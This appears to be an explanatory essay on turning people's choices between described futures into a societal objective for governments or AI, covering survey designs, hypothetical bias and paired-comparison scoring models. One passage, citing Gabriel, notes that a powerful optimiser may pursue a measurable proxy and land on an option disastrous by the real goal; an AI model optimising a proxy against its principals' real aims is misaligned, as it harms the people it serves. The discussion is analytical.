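# Inferring a society's objectives from people's comparisons of described futures

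## What is being inferred, and from what

To find out what a population wants, governments, survey researchers and AI developers can write short descriptions of possible futures, such as two societies in the year 2060, and ask people which future they would rather have. They can then combine the answers into a goal that a government or an AI system could pursue.

In Society A, most adults work about fifteen hours a week. Machines do the rest, and every household receives an equal share of what they produce. A national agency decides which machines anyone may build, and few people start businesses.

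In society B, most adults work full time in jobs they chose. Average income is a third higher than in society A, but a tenth of the population owns nearly all the machines. Anyone may build a machine that passes a safety test.

Which is better?

Suppose that 3,000 people answer and 1,800 of them choose society A. This shows only that 1,800 people chose one short description over another. To turn this into a goal, a researcher would ask the same people to compare many more pairs, varying the hours, the incomes and the ownership. She would use each person's answers to estimate a score for every society that such descriptions can specify, and then merge the 3,000 sets of scores into one. Finally, she would give the merged score to a ministry or a machine, with the instruction to bring about whichever attainable society scores highest.

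In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) have this kind of ambition for all of humanity. They want governments, companies and eventually advanced AI to act on the "will of humanity", by which they mean every person's considered judgments about which of all possible futures they prefer, so far as those judgments determine what the person does. They would record it in a "will matrix", a table with a row for each person and a column for each item, where an item may be a sentence, a video about how the world could be, or a virtual-reality tour of a new city. They acknowledge that getting from the table to a single decision, which the imagined researcher did in half a sentence, requires a rule for combining the rows, and they take no firm position on which rule is right.

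### Preferences, scores and objectives

A preference is someone's comparative evaluation, as when Maria prefers society A to society B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes this from the impersonal claim that A is better than B, and from a judgment about one thing alone, such as "A is good". Maria may prefer A while thinking both societies are dreadful. The question about 2060 is carelessly worded, because some people may answer "Which is better?" with what they would like for themselves and others with what they think best for everyone.

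A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for the options a person prefers. Maria prefers A to B if and only if u(A) > u(B), so if she prefers A, the function could assign u(A) = 2 and u(B) = 1. Economists once used "utility" to mean an amount of pleasure, but now the numbers only represent her preferences. Such a function exists only if her preferences are complete (she can rank any two options, or call them equal) and transitive (if she ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, she ranks A at least as high as C). Real people's preferences may violate both conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example of incompleteness is a person who cannot say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids in Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. If an interviewer accepts only those two answers, the interviewer will record a preference even though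 she cannot say which she prefers.

How much the numbers mean depends on the scale. On an ordinal scale, only their order matters. If Maria ranks three societies A, B, C, then the scores 3, 2, 1 and the scores 100, 2, 1 describe her ranking equally well. On an interval scale, differences matter too. Temperature in Celsius is an example, since the step from 27 to 29 degrees equals the step from 41 to 43. The distinction goes back to the psychologist S. S. Stevens. *On measurement scales neither ordinal nor interval* recounts his 1946 rules for using each scale, one of which forbids averaging ordinal numbers, because the result can depend on which scores are used for the same ranking. If Tom ranks the societies B, C, A, with scores of 3, 2 and 1, then adding his scores to Maria's 3, 2, 1 puts B first, with 5 points against 4 for A. If Maria's scores are 100, 2, 1 instead, A comes first with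 101.

A single choice between A and B shows which one a person ranks higher, but not by how much. The classic way to get an interval scale is to use gambles, a method Frank Ramsey pioneered in the 1920s and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern refined in 1944. Suppose Maria is indifferent between society B for certain and a gamble with a 70 percent chance of A and a 30 percent chance of C. If her scores for A and C are u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, then u(B) must be 0.7. This fixes the spacing of Maria's scores, but doesn't show whether one unit for her equals one unit for Tom.

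A societal objective is a single ranking or score over possible futures, such as the total of everyone's scores, that someone takes to represent what a whole society wants. An optimizer is a person, institution or machine that searches many options for the one that scores highest on a given objective. For example, a planning ministry would be an optimizer if it compared ten thousand possible budgets and adopted the one with the highest score.

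### The inference in six premises

The data, then, are choices between texts, and the conclusion is that an optimizer should pursue a particular societal objective. Six premises would connect them:

1. A description conveys a future well enough for people to judge it.
2. People's choices reflect the futures and not the wording.
3. The preference would survive living in the chosen future.
4. Many people's preferences combine into one objective.
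5. That objective has a claim on what a society should pursue.
6. The objective remains a good guide when something powerful pursues it.

The description of society A omits crime, war, climate, families and what people do with their free days. Respondents have to fill these in or ignore them, so two people who both choose A may have quite different societies in mind. Real descriptions can be even less detailed. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises in thirteen words a future in which people, cyborgs and uploaded minds live in peace without property.

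Whether a description is worded neutrally is a separate concern from how complete it is. "A tenth of the population owns nearly all the machines" and "nine people in ten own almost none of the machines" describe the same society B. If the second version moved people toward A, that would be a framing effect, a change in choice caused by rewording alone.

The premise about living in the chosen future rules out choices that people would regret, but it does not always leave exactly one choice. Maria might choose society A for its short working week and find after two years that she misses her job, in which case her preference has not survived. But if people who live in A come to like A, and people who live in B come to like B, then either choice would survive, and survival could not be used to decide between them.

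The fourth premise shifts the subject from individuals to a population. A researcher's report that most people prefer society A does not represent the 1,200 people who chose B. Combining preferences is harder with three or more futures, because the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings then satisfies a short list of reasonable-looking conditions.

Nothing so far concerns what anyone ought to do. Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that studying what people do or already believe cannot by itself settle what should happen, because people could be mistaken. A large majority might prefer a society that treats a minority badly, even with full information and in the clearest possible terms. The fifth premise therefore needs a moral or political argument, which better survey methods cannot provide.

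Even an accurate and legitimate objective may be unsafe to optimize, because the respondents compared only a few dozen societies that somebody thought worth describing. An optimizer searches far more widely and picks whichever option scores highest, perhaps one that no respondent imagined. Gabriel describes systems trained by trial and error to maximize a reward as "very powerful optimisers" and warns that such a system will probably work toward a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real goal. Even if the proxy is almost right, the option that scores best on it could be disastrous by the standard of the real goal.

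Few uses of such surveys need all six premises. A newspaper that reports which description its readers liked needs none of them. A minister who wants to know whether voters would welcome the prospect of society A needs the first two, and can leave open whether voters would still like it in 2060. Someone who wants only to rule out futures that almost everybody rejects needs only a much weaker fourth premise, because ruling out the worst options does not require a complete ranking of the rest. The programme of handing a finished objective to a powerful system needs every premise at full strength.

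### Behaviour, principles and policies

People show what they want every day by what they buy, where they move and how they spend their time, so one could try to infer their objectives without describing futures to them. Economists call preferences inferred from such choices revealed preferences, and in 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without referring to mental states. Inference from behaviour is attractive because the data are plentiful and people give something up when they choose.

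Behaviour cannot reveal what people think of the futures that matter most, because those futures have not happened. Nobody has yet had the chance to move to society A or to stay away from it. Gabriel argues more generally that revealed preferences give reliable information only about choices people meet in real life, which leaves out rare but morally important cases such as emergencies. He adds that many different goals can explain the same conduct. A woman who commutes for two hours a day may love her house or her job, or may hate moving. But people seem to have preferences even over things they cannot choose between, such as the different versions of Paradise that the Stanford Encyclopedia mentions, and one way to learn about these preferences is to ask.

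Environmental economists reached the same conclusion decades ago. A person may be willing to pay to protect a wilderness she will never visit, but her purchases generally do not show this, as Carson (2012) explains in *Contingent Valuation*. Economists therefore tell a sample of people about a government plan and its cost, and ask whether they would support it. Carson counts thousands of such studies in over 130 countries. The OECD lists flexibility among the strengths of these questions, because they need no existing market and so can in principle cover future changes as well as past ones.

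This precedent only partly supports questions about 2060. Carson says a good survey persuades respondents that the government may act on the results and that they would have to pay if the plan went ahead. Under those conditions, Carson argues, a properly built yes-or-no question gives people the same incentives as a binding ballot proposition. Konya and colleagues similarly hold that one can detect a person's will only in deliberate actions whose effect on the future everyone involved understands. A respondent who picks society A on a screen pays no tax for it and has little reason to think that her choice makes that society more likely.

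Researchers can also ask people for principles instead of showing them described futures. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) draws on PRISM, a survey in which 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries wrote, in their own words, how they would instruct an AI language model to behave. The answers averaged 40 words, and the paper treats them as "top of mind" preferences. Open questions like this let people raise matters that no survey designer had thought of, and a principle, unlike a description, can apply to situations that nobody has foreseen. But people agree on principles easily. Fathom's *AI Governance*, an account of a national poll by an American non-profit organisation, complains that nearly everyone agrees that child safety matters, and that this does little to guide policy. Fathom's pollsters responded by attaching drawbacks to the principles and then making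 respondents choose between them. A pair of described futures already includes such conflicts, since anyone who chooses society A for its equal shares must also accept its agency that licenses machines.

Voting on policies is the most familiar alternative, and its results can bind a government. Surveys imitate it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, asked people how far they agree that AI requires regulation. A person's answer depends on both what she wants and what she expects regulation to do. (The same survey asked separately how predictable people think the consequences of AI are.) Konya and colleagues give the example of a voter who opposes a tax law because he believes it will raise his taxes, when it would actually lower them, so his vote doesn't reflect his goal. A described future avoids this error by stipulating the outcome, so respondents don't have to forecast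 anything. But a preference for society A doesn't establish which laws, if any, would lead there.

### Surveys, polls and assemblies

Scenario surveys ask people to rate, rank or choose between described futures. Tegmark's *Superintelligence survey* (2017) asked readers which of twelve futures, with or without superintelligent AI, they would prefer. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* presents a more recent variant, in which the firm Blue Rose Research asked 12,000 Americans to imagine a single future where robots and AI do almost all paid work, and to say what they would want in it.

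Deliberative polls try to measure considered preferences, which people hold after learning the relevant facts and weighing arguments on several sides. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, organisers survey a random sample, send its members balanced briefing materials, and bring them together for a weekend to talk in small groups and question experts and politicians. The organisers then ask the original questions again.

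Alignment assemblies gather public input meant to guide how developers build, test or govern AI systems. The Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public participation in technology, gave them this name. In *We should all get to decide what to do about AI*, it says they bring ordinary people together, online and in person, to align technology with collective values.

Of these practices, only scenario surveys regularly put whole futures in front of people. Fishkin and Luskin, the political scientists most closely associated with deliberative polling, define it as a survey about policy issues or electoral choices. In one pilot of its *Alignment Assemblies*, the Collective Intelligence Project worked with the AI company Anthropic mainly to find out which behavioural principles the public wants AI to follow. People are not usually asked to choose between two described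 societies in either deliberative polls or assemblies. Deliberative polls can still show how far information and discussion change people's answers, and assemblies can show how a developer might turn public answers into a machine's behaviour.

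## Scenario surveys and what a described future leaves out

The description of society A in 2060 gives only a few facts about it. Suppose respondents would also care about twenty yes-or-no questions it leaves open, such as whether people may emigrate and whether a single parent can afford a home. Then 2^20 different societies, just over a million, fit the description. A respondent who picks society A has judged only the one that came to mind, or a vague mix of several.

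What people assume about details a description leaves out can decide which future they choose. Suppose that Maria and Tom agree about what makes a society good. Both would give 10 points to a society with guaranteed jobs if the jobs pay well, 0 points if they pay badly, and 6 points to a society with a guaranteed income. A survey offers them "guaranteed jobs" or "guaranteed income" and doesn't mention pay. Maria thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the jobs would pay well, so they are worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 points to her on average, and she picks jobs. Tom thinks the chance is 40 percent, so the jobs are worth 4 points to him, and he picks the income. Their answers look like a disagreement about values, although they disagree only about what wages to expect.

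More generally, a person's score for a description d is an average over the societies w that fit it:

score(d) = Σ P(w | d) × u(w)

Here u(w) is how much the person likes society w, and P(w | d) is how probable she thinks that society is, given the description. A choice between descriptions depends on both, so the choice alone cannot separate them. Few people do such sums in their heads. Someone who instead pictures a single society gives the others no weight, so her answer depends even more on what the wording happened to evoke.

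### Sketches, labels and profiles

Survey designers mostly describe futures in three forms. A narrative sketch describes how a society works and what life in it is like, in a paragraph or a chapter. A short labelled vision has a name and perhaps one sentence. A conjoint profile is a table of features, such as working hours or ownership. The researcher randomly varies the values of these features across respondents.

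Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* discusses twelve futures at length, and Conn's summary gives each a name and a sentence or two. When Tegmark asked the public in 2017 which they preferred, the survey's web page pointed readers to the summary and, for more detail, to the book's fifth chapter. Some respondents may therefore have read a whole chapter before choosing, and others only the summary.

The summary describes "Enslaved God" as a future in which humans confine a superintelligent AI and use it to produce enormous wealth, for good or bad "depending on the human controllers". A generous democracy and a tyranny both fit this description, so someone who rejects the scenario may be rejecting only the tyranny. In "Benevolent Dictator", an AI enforces strict rules, and most people, according to the summary, view this as a good thing. The description therefore includes the inhabitants' favourable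 verdict on the society that the respondent is supposed to judge.

Tegmark published the answers of the first 14,866 people to take the survey. They were volunteers who responded to an open invitation in a book about AI and on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced technology. A random sample of that size would estimate a population's percentages to within about one point, but these respondents were not randomly selected, and people who seek out a questionnaire on superintelligence probably differ from those who don't. The large sample therefore does little to show what other people want.

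### Guaranteed jobs or guaranteed income

A more recent survey shows how much the label given to a future can matter. *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports the eighth of the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues*, online sessions of 15 to 60 minutes in which people answer questions and discuss AI. The organisation ran it with the Windfall Trust in February 2026 and surveyed 1,041 people in 64 countries. Participants considered a future in which AI handles most tasks, and chose between a "Guaranteed Jobs Society", with shorter hours and better conditions, and a "Guaranteed Income Society", where work is no longer central. Overall, 52 percent chose the jobs society and 39 percent chose the income society. The jobs society had a clear lead in Africa, Asia, Europe and South America, and a narrower one in North America, at 47.2 percent to 40.8.

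Participants also explained their choices and voted on one another's explanations. People who preferred jobs wrote about identity, purpose and social connection, and 60 percent agreed that working is part of one's purpose in life. People who preferred the income wrote that they could do meaningful things without having to work to survive, and 62 percent agreed. These reasons hardly conflict, because both groups want a meaningful life and differ over which society would provide it, much as Maria and Tom do.

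Other explanations were predictions that a guaranteed income would lead to drinking, drugs, boredom and violence, none of which the description mentions. The share who agreed that the income would breed laziness and decadence ranged from 10 percent among Buddhist participants to 75 percent in Indonesia. Comparisons between small groups are rough, because each country contributed only sixteen people on average. Financially precarious participants also preferred guaranteed jobs, except for those who disliked their current job, who split about evenly. Some people seem to have imagined their own workplace when judging the Guaranteed Jobs Society.

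Neither label gives an amount of money. A person who chose jobs for the sense of purpose might change her mind if the jobs paid half as much as the guaranteed income. Lehner (2026), in *What Do Unemployed Workers Want*, tested the effect of the amount in a representative telephone survey of unemployed people in Austria. Each respondent heard a monthly amount of €1,000 (about the average unemployment benefit), €1,500 (a low wage) or €2,000. Higher amounts raised support for both policies, and willingness to accept a guaranteed job rose most sharply between €1,000 and €1,500. Guaranteed jobs stayed more popular than guaranteed income as the amount changed. But Lehner also asked about each policy separately and found that most people supported both, which a question that makes people pick one cannot show.

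The labels also don't specify whether work is compulsory. A guaranteed job could be an offer that anyone may decline, or a duty that people can refuse only by losing all support. Someone may like the idea of the offer but hate the duty. Job guarantees as economists usually propose them are voluntary, as Lehner points out, but respondents have no particular reason to know that. In the other society, work is "no longer central", which could mean that jobs are scarce or that nobody needs one. If anyone who wants paid work can still find it, people can take the income and keep their jobs, and the main argument for the Guaranteed Jobs Society is much weaker.

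The described futures also leave out who would assign the jobs or pay out the income, and 56 percent of the participants distrust their government to do what is right. The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that this distrust also explains their answers about cash and public services. Someone who would gladly take a job with the town library might refuse one from a ministry that fires its critics. A government that pays everyone's income could likewise threaten to stop paying. One participant preferred jobs because they wanted to be self-reliant, and they probably weren't imagining a job assigned by a state employment office.

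It is unclear even what the work would be. If AI handles most tasks, the guaranteed jobs might be the few that only people can do, or they might exist to keep people occupied. Purpose is a good reason to want the first kind of job but not the second. When asked about their present jobs, 66.8 percent of participants said they make a meaningful contribution to the world, but only 26.6 percent said their job met their own definition of a good one. The Collective Intelligence Project concludes that people are defending what jobs at their best should provide. If so, many participants compared an ideal version of the society with guaranteed jobs to an ordinary version of the other society.

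If one in eight of the people who chose jobs had switched after learning a detail missing from the description, the two societies would have tied. Also, only the jobs came with shorter hours and better conditions, so we can't conclude from the 52 percent that people prefer guaranteed work itself to a guaranteed income.

The sample adds more uncertainty. Participants were recruited through Prolific, a company that finds people for online studies, and 67 percent were under 35. They were also more urban and more digitally engaged than the world's population. Where participants were hard to find, Prolific let people from any country in the region join on a first-come, first-served basis. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* calls the participants in the earlier rounds a representative sample of the globe, which seems too strong. The organisation is more careful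 about the eighth round, which it says is not a nationally representative poll. Still, the preference for jobs is not unique to this sample. Ramamurti reports that the 12,000 Americans in the Blue Rose Research poll also preferred a jobs guarantee to a universal basic income.

### One-line scenarios

Some surveys describe each future in a single line so that they can cover more of them. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) presented 71 statements about AI in ten years' time, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat", to 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts. Each person rated a random 15 statements for likelihood, personal risk and usefulness, and said whether the development would be positive or negative if it came true. The researchers converted the ratings to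 a scale from −100 to +100. Half the public sample finished the questionnaire in under ten minutes. According to Petrova (2026), in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, the researchers collected the data in early 2023, so the levels of the ratings may be out of date.

People don't seem to approve of a future simply because they think it is coming. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which analyses the same public sample, compares the average ratings of the 71 scenarios and finds a correlation of 0.054 between likelihood and value. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 a perfect one.) Value correlated strongly with usefulness, at 0.904, and negatively with risk, at −0.800. Comparing individuals' average ratings instead, Brauner and colleagues found that experts who thought the developments more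 likely also rated them more positively, with a correlation of 0.39, compared with 0.04 for the public. Perhaps people who expect much of AI and like what they expect are more inclined to work on it, but we can't tell from the survey.

This is fairly good news for scenario surveys, since it suggests that ordinary respondents can separate what they expect from what they want. But the likelihood question covered only the scenario as written, not what else people assumed would be true if it came about, which is where Maria and Tom differed.

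Ratings of self-driving cars illustrate the difference. The public and the experts both thought the cars likely, rating them +69 and +60. But the experts rated their value at +50, while the public rated it at +4. The experts considered them slightly safe, with a risk rating of −11, while the public rated the risk at +36. The experts may have imagined cars that rarely crash, while the public imagined cars that often do. Or both groups may have imagined the same cars, with the public caring more about the crashes that remain. Both explanations are consistent with the ratings and with the statement that AI drives cars independently.

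The public gave "AI destroys humanity" an average value of −43, which is less negative than the −51 for AI that supervises our private life. It is far more likely that many respondents did not picture the end of humanity in the few seconds they spent on the item than that Germans would prefer extinction to being watched by a machine at home. Brauner and colleagues describe the ratings as emotional reactions more than careful weighing of outcomes. The experts did rate the destruction of humanity lower (−81) than surveillance (−67). Ratings like the public's may be a reasonable guide to what sounds alarming, but they can't be used to rank outcomes.

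### Profiles built from features

A conjoint experiment makes some of the hidden comparisons explicit. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, showing them pairs of proposals for regulating AI. The eight possible proposals differed in three features: their aim (people's safety or technological innovation), who would write the rules (governments or technology firms) and the level at which the rules would apply (national or international). Each respondent judged nine pairs, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare.

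A proposal's aim mattered most. People chose proposals for safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals for innovation. They also favored governments and international rules, but by only about a quarter as much. In about 43 percent of the pairs, both proposals had the same aim, which narrowed the overall gap, so when the aims differed, people must have chosen safety roughly 60 percent of the time. The preference for safety held in all three areas of use, but in China it was too small to distinguish statistically from chance. For AI in the workplace, respondents had no clear preference between governments and firms.

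The researchers varied the features independently, so the effect of safety cannot come from safety appearing more often alongside government rules. But random variation does not control for features missing from the table. A respondent who reads "innovation" may think of lost jobs, and her dislike of unemployment will then show up as a dislike of innovation. Ideally, changing one listed feature would not change what people assume about the unlisted ones, a condition called "information equivalence" in survey research. To get closer to it, the researchers described the features in parallel, neutral language and opened each topic with a balanced account of AI's benefits and risks. Everyone reads the same account, but people may still draw different conclusions from it.

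Adding more features would leave less to the imagination, but a table with twenty rows is hard to read and even harder to compare with another. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* used only three features so that respondents could manage the comparison, and it described proposals for rules, which are far simpler than societies. A survey that describes a whole future must either omit most of what matters or require people to keep a great deal in mind.

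### Letting people describe the future themselves

Another approach is to have respondents write down what a description leaves out. In *Particip-AI*, Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) asked 295 Americans to think of tasks that an AI might do now or in five to ten years, and to choose one. Participants wrote down how this use could benefit people, how it could go wrong through failure or misuse, and who would feel the effects. Then they imagined that nobody ever developed it, or that a government banned it, and described the benefits and harms of that world too. They said whether developers should go ahead only after completing these steps. Half of the participants took more than 25 minutes to do this for a single use of AI.

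Participants' ratings of the world without the technology were more closely related to their final decisions than their ratings of the world with it. This matters for other scenario surveys, most of which describe the new thing and leave people to guess what would happen without it. However, each participant invented a different use and different consequences, so the answers are better evidence of how people think than of which futures a population prefers.

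Anthropic went further and offered no described futures at all. In December 2025 it interviewed about 81,000 people, each of whom, as The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* recounts, had an open-ended conversation with an AI. Respondents who want guaranteed jobs can explain in such an interview that they mean well-paid, voluntary ones. Simpson, who compares government AI strategies with both the interviews and the eighth Global Dialogue, treats the two as complementary and notes that the interviews cover people who already use AI. (So, in effect, does the Global Dialogue, where 98 percent of participants encounter AI at least weekly.)

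Open interviews avoid the problem of vague options, but they do not produce a ranking. If one person talks about her children and another about his wages, neither has said whether a society with better schools and lower pay would be an improvement. A person who never mentions government may be content with any government, or may not have thought of it. To get comparisons, a researcher would have to describe the same alternatives to everyone, and those descriptions could again be vague.

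### Do choices on a screen predict real ones?

People may also choose differently in a survey than they would when something is at stake, a difference that economists call hypothetical bias. The classic evidence comes from willingness-to-pay surveys in environmental economics. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, note that the sums people state for public goods are often a highly unreliable guide to what they would actually pay. Surveys also regularly overestimate how many people will vote, although they tend to predict election results well.

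The same three researchers tested choices between profiles against real votes. Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held referendums on individual immigrants' applications for citizenship. Voters received a leaflet briefly describing each applicant, then accepted or rejected each one by secret ballot. In 2014 the researchers surveyed 1,979 citizens, drawn at random from the same municipalities, and showed them invented applicants. The profiles listed seven characteristics that closely matched those on the leaflets, including sex, age, country of origin, education and language skills. Each respondent saw profiles in one of five formats, on ten screens.

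In the real referendums, origin mattered far more than anything else. Voters rejected applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia at rates 15 to 19 percentage points higher than those for otherwise similar applicants from the Netherlands. People had an obvious motive to hide this from an interviewer. In a 2008 poll, according to Washington Monthly's *Xenophobia and Citizenship in Switzerland* (2013), 88 percent of Swiss voters said that naturalization decisions should not discriminate by country of origin. The best survey format, which showed two applicants side by side in a table and asked for a verdict on each, nevertheless reproduced the penalty almost exactly.

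Hainmueller and colleagues compared 21 effects, such as the effect of being Turkish rather than Dutch, with the same effects in the real votes. The errors below are in percentage points. The last column gives the share of respondents who accepted every applicant they saw, which may mean they weren't paying much attention.

| Format | Average error | Largest error | Accepted everyone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
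| Two profiles in a table, verdict on each | 2 | 9 | 56% |
| Two profiles in a table, must choose one | 4 | 21 | not possible |
| Two profiles in prose, verdict on each | 3 | 15 | 63% |
| One profile in a table | 5 | 19 | 70% |
| One profile in prose | 4 | 17 | 72% |
| Students and university staff, must choose one | 7 | 28 | not possible |

A single profile in prose looked most like the real leaflet, yet in that format the researchers found no statistically clear effect of origin. They think side-by-side comparison makes people engage with the task, and the last column supports this. That favours pairwise comparisons of futures. But people who had to choose one applicant from each pair overestimated the advantage of long residence by as much as 21 points, so forcing a choice can distort the results.

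Even the best format predicted that voters would reject only about 21 percent of the actual applicants, when they rejected 37 percent. A survey of futures could likewise show correctly that people care more about ownership than about working hours, yet give a badly wrong estimate of how many of them would accept the society described. The choice of respondents also mattered. Students and staff at a university in Zurich did not penalize Turkish and Yugoslav applicants, which is a reason for caution about any survey of young people online or of volunteers, however large.

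The Swiss test depended on conditions that comparisons of whole futures cannot meet. Voters generally had only the leaflet, so the survey could give its respondents the same information. Thousands of applicants also had different combinations of characteristics, which let the researchers estimate the effect of each characteristic. No electorate has ever chosen between whole societies from written descriptions, let alone thousands of times. People choose between existing countries when they emigrate, but they also weigh visas, languages and relatives, and the countries differ in too many ways for anyone to isolate the effect of one difference. At most one of the described societies will exist by 2060, so researchers could ask its inhabitants whether they like it but could not observe them choosing between it and the alternative.

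Smaller parts of a future are easier to check. Lehner mentions trials of guaranteed income in Finland and Germany, and a job guarantee in the Austrian town of Marienthal, where long-term unemployed people were very willing to work. Such a trial lets researchers compare what people say about a guaranteed job with what they do when offered one. However, the people in Marienthal took their jobs in a country where most adults still work for a living. The Global Dialogue's questions were about a world in which AI handles most tasks, where people might want something quite different.

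## Turning comparisons into a measure of preference

Gambles can show how strongly someone prefers one society to another, but few people could say which gamble between two societies they would trade for a third. Psychologists have an easier way to measure strength of preference, which uses the variation in answers to the same comparison. If 95 percent of answers favour one of two societies, people probably value it much more than the other, while if the answers split almost evenly, people probably value the two about equally.

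### From percentages to scores

The psychologist Louis Thurstone turned this idea into a theory in 1927. He supposed that an item makes a slightly different impression each time a person judges it. Society A may appeal to Maria a little more on Monday than on Thursday, and when she compares it with B, she picks whichever appeals more at that moment. The larger the gap in average appeal between the two societies, the less often these fluctuations reverse their order. So the percentage of answers in favour of A indicates the size of this gap relative to the size of the fluctuations.

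Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, writes the idea as a single formula:

P(A beats B) = F(a − b)

Here a and b are the scores of the two societies, and F is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the scores are the same. Thurstone used the normal curve. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry used the logistic curve, which has a similar shape but a simpler formula:

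P(A beats B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

where exp(a) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power a. It follows that the odds of A beating B are exp(a − b), so the gap between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds.

Suppose A beats B in 70 percent of answers, and B beats a third society, C, in 60 percent. The odds are 7/3 and 3/2. In the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of A beating C are their product, 7/3 × 3/2 = 3.5, which is a probability of 3.5/4.5, or about 78 percent. If C's score is 0, B's is 0.41 and A's is 1.25. Thurstone's curve also gives 78 percent, and *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) notes that the two models generally produce nearly identical estimates.

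The method can make this prediction without anyone comparing A with C, which is much of its appeal. A hundred futures form 4,950 pairs, and a researcher can score all hundred futures after asking people about a fraction of the pairs.

But suppose the researcher does ask about A and C, and A wins only 55 percent of the time. With twenty answers per pair, this could be luck. With a thousand, the margin of error is about three points, so something must be wrong with the model. Perhaps people consider different things for each pair, such as ownership when they compare A with B and the licensing of machines when they compare A with C. Or perhaps A and C are so different that people find them hard to compare and answer almost at random. The usual versions of both models don't allow for this, because they assume the same amount of noise in every pair.

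Respondents may also each be consistent but disagree with one another. Suppose 55 percent rank the societies A, B, C, 25 percent rank them C, B, A, 15 percent rank them C, A, B, and 5 percent rank them B, C, A. Then A beats B in 70 percent of answers, B beats C in 60 percent, and A beats C in 55 percent, even though each person's answers never change. A single set of fitted scores would describe none of these groups well. To distinguish this case from the others, the researcher would have to ask the same people about all three pairs, preferably more than once. A researcher who never asks about A and C will not notice the problem and will report 78 percent for that pair.

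### What the scores leave open

Adding 10 to every score doesn't change any prediction, because the formula uses only the differences between scores. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and researchers choose it for convenience. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) recommends making the scores sum to zero, since this minimizes the total variance of the estimates. Cattelan instead sets one item's score to zero when analysing the choices of 303 Viennese students among six foreign universities. Stockholm, the least popular, scores 0, Paris 0.56 and London 0.98. These scores don't show whether the students would enjoy a semester in Stockholm because, as Cattelan points out, two people can give identical answers when one likes every item and the other dislikes them all.

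The unit is arbitrary too, because the model measures the distance between two futures relative to the noise in a person's answers. Suppose Maria picks A over B in 70 percent of repeated questions and Tom picks it in 95 percent. The gap between A and B is then 0.85 for Maria and 2.94 for Tom. Tom may care more about the difference, or he may just read more carefully. Either way, a researcher who adds their scores together gives Tom about three and a half times Maria's influence over this pair.

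Even the relative size of the gaps depends on the assumed curve. If A beats B in 99 percent of answers and B beats C in 60 percent, the first gap is eleven times the second on the logistic curve but nine times on the normal curve. Finding out which curve is right would take a very large survey, because they predict almost the same result for A against C, 99.3 percent on the logistic curve and 99.5 percent on the normal. If A beats B every time, the estimated gap is infinite, which would be a common problem in surveys that include futures almost everyone rejects. Statisticians can force a finite estimate, but its size depends partly on the method they choose.

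When options consist of features, researchers often assume that a score is a weighted sum of them. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, fitted a model of this kind to people's choices about which of two patients should receive a kidney. Applied to two societies, it says:

a − b = Σ (weight of feature) × (difference between A and B in that feature)

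If both societies in every pair hold free elections, respondents would give the same answers whether they care nothing about elections or would give up everything else to keep them. A score estimated from these answers omits elections, as if they were worth nothing.

### Scoring ideas in a wiki survey

Researchers can reduce the risk of missing something important by letting respondents add to the list. All Our Ideas is a website where anyone can set up a pairwise wiki survey, which consists of one question and a growing collection of possible answers. Respondents choose between two answers at a time and can submit new ones for others to judge. *Wiki surveys* (Salganik and Levy, 2012) describes how the New York City Mayor's Office used the site to ask for ideas for "a greener, greater New York City". The office started with 25 ideas. Over about four months, 1,436 respondents responded to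 pairs nearly 32,000 times and submitted 464 new ideas, of which the office accepted 244. Eight of the ten highest-scoring ideas came from respondents. The top idea was to ban fracking in the area that supplies the city's drinking water, which officials would have described more vaguely as protecting the watershed.

An idea's score is the estimated chance, in percent, that it would beat a randomly chosen idea for a randomly chosen respondent. To calculate it, Salganik and Levy first use Thurstone's model to estimate how much each respondent values each idea. These estimates form a table much like Konya and colleagues' will matrix. From the table, Salganik and Levy calculate how likely the idea is to beat each of the others for each respondent, then average those chances.

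In the example of the three societies, A beats B in 70 percent of answers and C in a predicted 78 percent, so its score is the average, 74. B scores 45 and C scores 31. If we add a society D that always loses, B's score rises to 63, although people's opinion of B hasn't changed. A wiki-survey score is easier to understand than a Bradley–Terry score, but it depends on what else is in the collection.

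Most of the New York table is inferred, since few respondents saw more than a small part of the list. Salganik and Levy estimated about 376,000 values from 26,604 votes, filling the gaps by assuming that people who had not seen an idea resembled those who had. They give the example of a city where vegans love bicycles, everyone else hates them, and vegans vote more often. The model would then overestimate how much the other residents like bike racks. Salganik and Levy say they do not yet have good procedures for testing such assumptions.

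The website itself uses a quicker score, 100 × (wins + 1)/(wins + losses + 2), so that visitors can see results immediately. This ignores whether an idea beat popular or unpopular rivals, and gives someone who votes a hundred times a hundred times the influence of someone who votes once. Even so, its results correlated at about 0.95 with those of the full model. (The Collective Intelligence Project and OpenAI later used a wiki survey to rank risks from AI.)

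### Priorities that a single comparison cannot show

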